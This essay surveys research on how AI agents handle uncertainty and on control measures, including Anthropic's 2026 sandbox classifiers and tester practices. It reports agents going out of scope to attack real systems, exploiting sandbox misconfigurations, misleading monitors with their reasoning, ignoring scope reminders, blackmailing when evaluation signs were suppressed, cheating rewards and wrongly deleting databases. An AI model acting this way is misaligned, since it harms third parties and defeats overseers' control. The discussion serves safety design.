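A language model's beliefs are hard to inspect, but separate software can track the evidence and give the model a list of probabilities. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Werewolf, with nine language-model agents as players. Three were secretly werewolves. One of the others, the witch, could irreversibly poison a player, which helped the werewolves if her target wasn't one of them.

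The software estimated the probability that each player held each role and updated it after claims, votes and deaths, using weights that the researchers had set by hand. In 200 games, the agents saw a summary of these beliefs and an instruction to treat them as subjective. In another 200 games with the same random seeds, they didn't see any beliefs:

| | Without beliefs | With beliefs |
|---|---|---|
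| Games in which the witch used poison | 29 | 11 |
| Poisoned a player on her own side | 22 | 4 |
| Poisoned a werewolf | 7 | 7 |
| Games won by the werewolves' opponents | 20.5% | 39.0% |

The witch used poison less often with beliefs than without them, but had no fewer successes. The share of poisonings that hit the wrong player fell from 76 per cent without beliefs (95 per cent confidence interval 58 to 88) to 36 per cent with them (15 to 65). This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the counts are small and the confidence intervals overlap.

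It is also unclear why the beliefs helped. Agents' actions matched the software's top suspect only about 21 per cent of the time. The werewolves' opponents won 31.3 per cent of games when only the werewolves saw beliefs, compared with 25.3 per cent when only the opponents saw them. Being better informed therefore can't be the only reason players did better, and Gao and colleagues report an association and leave the mechanism open. A list of uncertain suspects may make agents more cautious.

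Telling agents more forcefully to follow the beliefs did not reliably help. Agents won 36.2 per cent of games with the forceful instruction and 41.2 per cent with the milder one, a difference well within the margin of error. At important moments, the beliefs often showed several players as about equally suspect, and an order to act on the top suspect could lead an agent to act confidently on a weak guess that was wrong.

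Werewolf is also much easier to track than a workplace. The software has a full list of players and roles, so the truth is always among the possibilities it considers. An agent that manages servers might never have considered that two environments share a storage volume, in which case that possibility would be missing from its list of probabilities.

### Testing beliefs before relying on them

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, go further by making an agent test its beliefs and drop those that fail. EvoBelief stores each belief as a rule that observation could contradict:

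C ∧ A ⇒ Y

Each rule in EvoBelief states that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, it should observe result Y. EvoBelief forms a rule when an action has an unexpected result, or when the agent needs to know something to decide what to do. The rule can't guide ordinary decisions until later evidence supports it. In most of the tests, this required supporting results with at least two different objects in at least two separate episodes. A success doesn't count as independent support if the agent succeeded because it followed the rule, which makes it harder for the agent to confirm a belief just by acting on it. Counterexamples narrow the rule or remove it from use.

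One test used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent had to cool a mug and believed it could use the fridge from across the kitchen. It received a message that nothing had happened, but did not recover within its limit of 50 decisions. An agent with EvoBelief had already learned from experience with bread and lettuce that it had to be standing at the open fridge. It walked there first and finished the task in ten decisions.

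With EvoBelief, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 66.4 per cent of these tasks, compared with 42.5 per cent for a version that couldn't learn rules and 35.1 per cent for a rival system, WorldEvolver. The gap between the two systems was much smaller in another comparison, where both could also look up earlier experiences. GPT-5.4 completed 76.9 per cent with EvoBelief and 72.4 per cent with WorldEvolver.

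The most relevant test for outdated beliefs was MiniGrid, in which the agent had to open a door and lift a box in the next room. Halfway through each series of 40 episodes, the key that worked changed from blue to green without warning. There was also a red key that matched the door and never worked. The table gives the percentage of episodes that the agents solved before and after the change:

| Version of the task | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
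|---|---|---|---|
| The box lifts only if the door is shut | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 61.7, then 95.0 |
| The door needs a second, empty-handed push | 1.7, then 0 | 6.7, then 16.7 | 78.3, then 81.7 |
| Easier version | 48.3, then 50.0 | 20.0, then 26.7 | 83.3, then 78.3 |

The researchers had developed EvoBelief on the layouts used for the two harder versions, but it also solved 69.6 per cent of episodes on new layouts of those versions, compared with 1.3 per cent for the same system without learned rules. When the researchers removed its ability to run experiments, the important rules never gained enough support and EvoBelief lost its advantage.

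Experiments and predictions both take effort. In MiniGrid, EvoBelief used about 8.5 calls to a language model for each decision, though in ALFWorld it needed fewer calls per task than the methods it was compared with because it finished sooner. Outside a text game, an agent that doesn't know what its actions will do can also hurt someone by experimenting. Wang and colleagues suggest that costly or irreversible experiments would need risk limits or human approval.

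EvoBelief also works only if the agent can see the result that would contradict a rule, so it would not help the factory agent that can't see where its waste goes.

### Asking for help when uncertain

An agent that recognises its uncertainty can ask a person before it acts, but it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) proposed one for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists several possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot acts if only one option is plausible and asks if more than one is.

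The method, called conformal prediction, uses past tasks to decide what counts as plausible. Suppose there are 99 past tasks with known answers, and the designers want the list of plausible options to include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. For each task, they record the probability that the model gave to the right answer. They sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 20 per cent. In a new task, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20 per cent. If the options have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, two remain and the robot asks. If they have 95, 4 and 1 per cent, only one remains and it acts.

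Setting the cut-off from past tasks corrects for overconfidence on familiar kinds of task. If the model often gave the right answer a probability of only 2 per cent, the cut-off would be lower and the robot would ask more often. But the 90 per cent guarantee is an average, and it assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones. An agent that is 99 per cent sure because it has read an outdated file will see one plausible option and carry on, unless the past tasks included enough outdated files to lower the cut-off. Guaranteeing a lower error rate also takes more data, and a rate of one error in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 past tasks.

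The helper can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote worker was, and each question takes up someone's time. An agent has to learn where it needs help. In the *Flappy Bird* experiment, an agent that learned this mainly by watching an expert scored worse than it did with no help.

### Agents that plan for the worst

Another approach is to make the agent give more weight to unlikely dangers. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that ranks its hypotheses about the world from most to least probable. The agent takes hypotheses from the top of the list until their combined probability passes a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses.

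Suppose an agent gives a 99 per cent chance that a server is a spare, 0.9 per cent that it is in use with a backup, and 0.1 per cent that it is in use without one. If β is 95 per cent, the agent considers only the first possibility and wipes the server. If β is 99.95 per cent, it considers all three and leaves the server alone, because in the worst case the server is in use and has no backup.

A pessimistic agent could end up doing nothing, so it can hand decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a program already known to be safe. The mentor does the exploring that would be dangerous for the agent. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause any kind of event that has never happened before. Over time, it performs at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

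The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose prior rules out the truth. It also concerns unprecedented events, and an agent deleting a company's database is no longer one. The agent in the proof is a mathematical ideal that would need far more computation than any real system has, but designers can borrow the idea by making an agent consider a few bad possibilities that it thinks unlikely.

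### Checks that ignore the agent's confidence

Asking for help and planning for the worst both rely to some extent on the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose it costs 2 to check that a file is safe to delete, and a wrong deletion costs 10,000. If the check catches every mistake, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a mistake is above:

2 / 10,000 = 0.02 per cent

An agent that estimates its error rate at 0.01 per cent expects to lose 1 by skipping the check, so it skips the check. If its true error rate is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 100. The agent's arithmetic is correct, so it would make the same decision every time it used that estimate.

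| True error rate | Expected cost without a check | Cost with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 |

Requiring the check wastes 1 per deletion if the agent is right about itself and saves 98 if it is wrong. The requirement is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the agent is overconfident in this way is more than about 1 in 99. That is a low threshold given how often the agents in these incidents were sure and mistaken, and it is a strong reason to require checks on irreversible actions however confident the agent is.

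A check helps only if it can reveal the mistake. At the higher error rate, a check that catches half of the errors reduces the expected loss from 100 to 52, including 2 for the check itself. A check that relies on the same outdated file that misled the agent catches nothing and raises the expected loss to 102. In the DataTalks.Club case, Terraform's list of deletions would have revealed the mistake, but a review based on the agent's account of the state file would not have.

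The agent also shouldn't decide which actions need a check, because it might be wrong about that too. If the PocketOS agent believed that its deletion affected only a staging environment, it would have classed the action as minor. A hosting company can avoid this problem by building the check into the delete command. The company can also keep deleted data for a week, which makes most deletions reversible and leaves fewer actions to check.

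People who approve too many harmless requests may stop reading them, or let the software approve them automatically, as happened with Terraform. Some actions leave no time for a check. Uber's software delayed emergency braking for a second, partly to confirm the hazard, and that delay used up most of the time the car had left to stop. Mandatory checks make sense where waiting is safe, as it nearly always is before deleting a database.

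### What Anthropic changed in August 2026

An agent's surroundings can limit the damage even if the agent observes badly, reasons badly and skips every check. After Claude models attacked real systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

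Anthropic then built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If it detects either, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger sandboxes and began monitoring most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

It asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several practices:

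- Run security tests without internet access by default, and confirm before each test that the environment is sealed.
- Ask the model to try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision, and to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task is possible to solve.
- State which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end the test if it goes out of scope.

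These practices address the known causes of the incidents. Three of the four models were looking for another way to continue after their original target had become unreachable or they had failed to find the flag there. Permission to give up made the research model stop when its target was down. Designers can't always be sure that a task is solvable, so it makes sense to give agents this permission as well, although they might then give up on hard tasks they could have finished.

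Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to damage outside the sandbox. Such mistakes are evidently common enough that a company shouldn't rely on getting every setting right. Several layers of protection help only if they can fail separately, since three restrictions in one settings file could all disappear through the same error.

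Anthropic gave no figures on how much the new measures reduce harm. A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, as Mythos 5's did. A monitor given the scope of the test should be harder to mislead, because it can check each address against a list. Adding a second monitor that receives only actions and network traffic would still be safer.

Human review can fail too. When Anthropic overhauled its training environments in April 2026, it flagged over 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

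### Truthful instructions and realistic tests

Anthropic also tells testers to phrase boundaries as instructions instead of claims. If someone leaves a connection open, an agent that believes "You do not have internet access" may conclude that the internet in front of it is fake, whereas "You should not access the internet" still applies. An instruction only works for as long as the agent follows it, and Mythos 5 mostly disregarded a reminder of its scope within a few turns.

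Making every instruction truthful may make some tests less accurate. Researchers who want to know how an agent would treat a real company may need it to believe that a fictional one is real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more willing to blackmail someone when researchers suppressed the internal signs that it thought it was in an evaluation, so an agent that is told it is being tested may look safer than it is.

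Telling an agent that its surroundings are simulated is much riskier than telling it that a simulated company is real. If the surroundings turn out to be real, the agent may attack real people while believing the attack is harmless. An agent that attacks a simulated company hurts nobody outside the test. A realistic test needs only the safer deception, because testers can invent a company, its staff and its emails without claiming anything about what the agent's actions can affect.

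Even the safer deception has a drawback if testers use it often. An agent that has met hundreds of invented companies has reason to suspect that the next one is invented too, and may treat a real customer's plea to stop as part of the test. Testers can limit this by giving the agent scope rules that apply whether the company is real or invented, such as a list of the only machines it may attack. The agent then doesn't have to work out whether anything else is real before leaving it alone.
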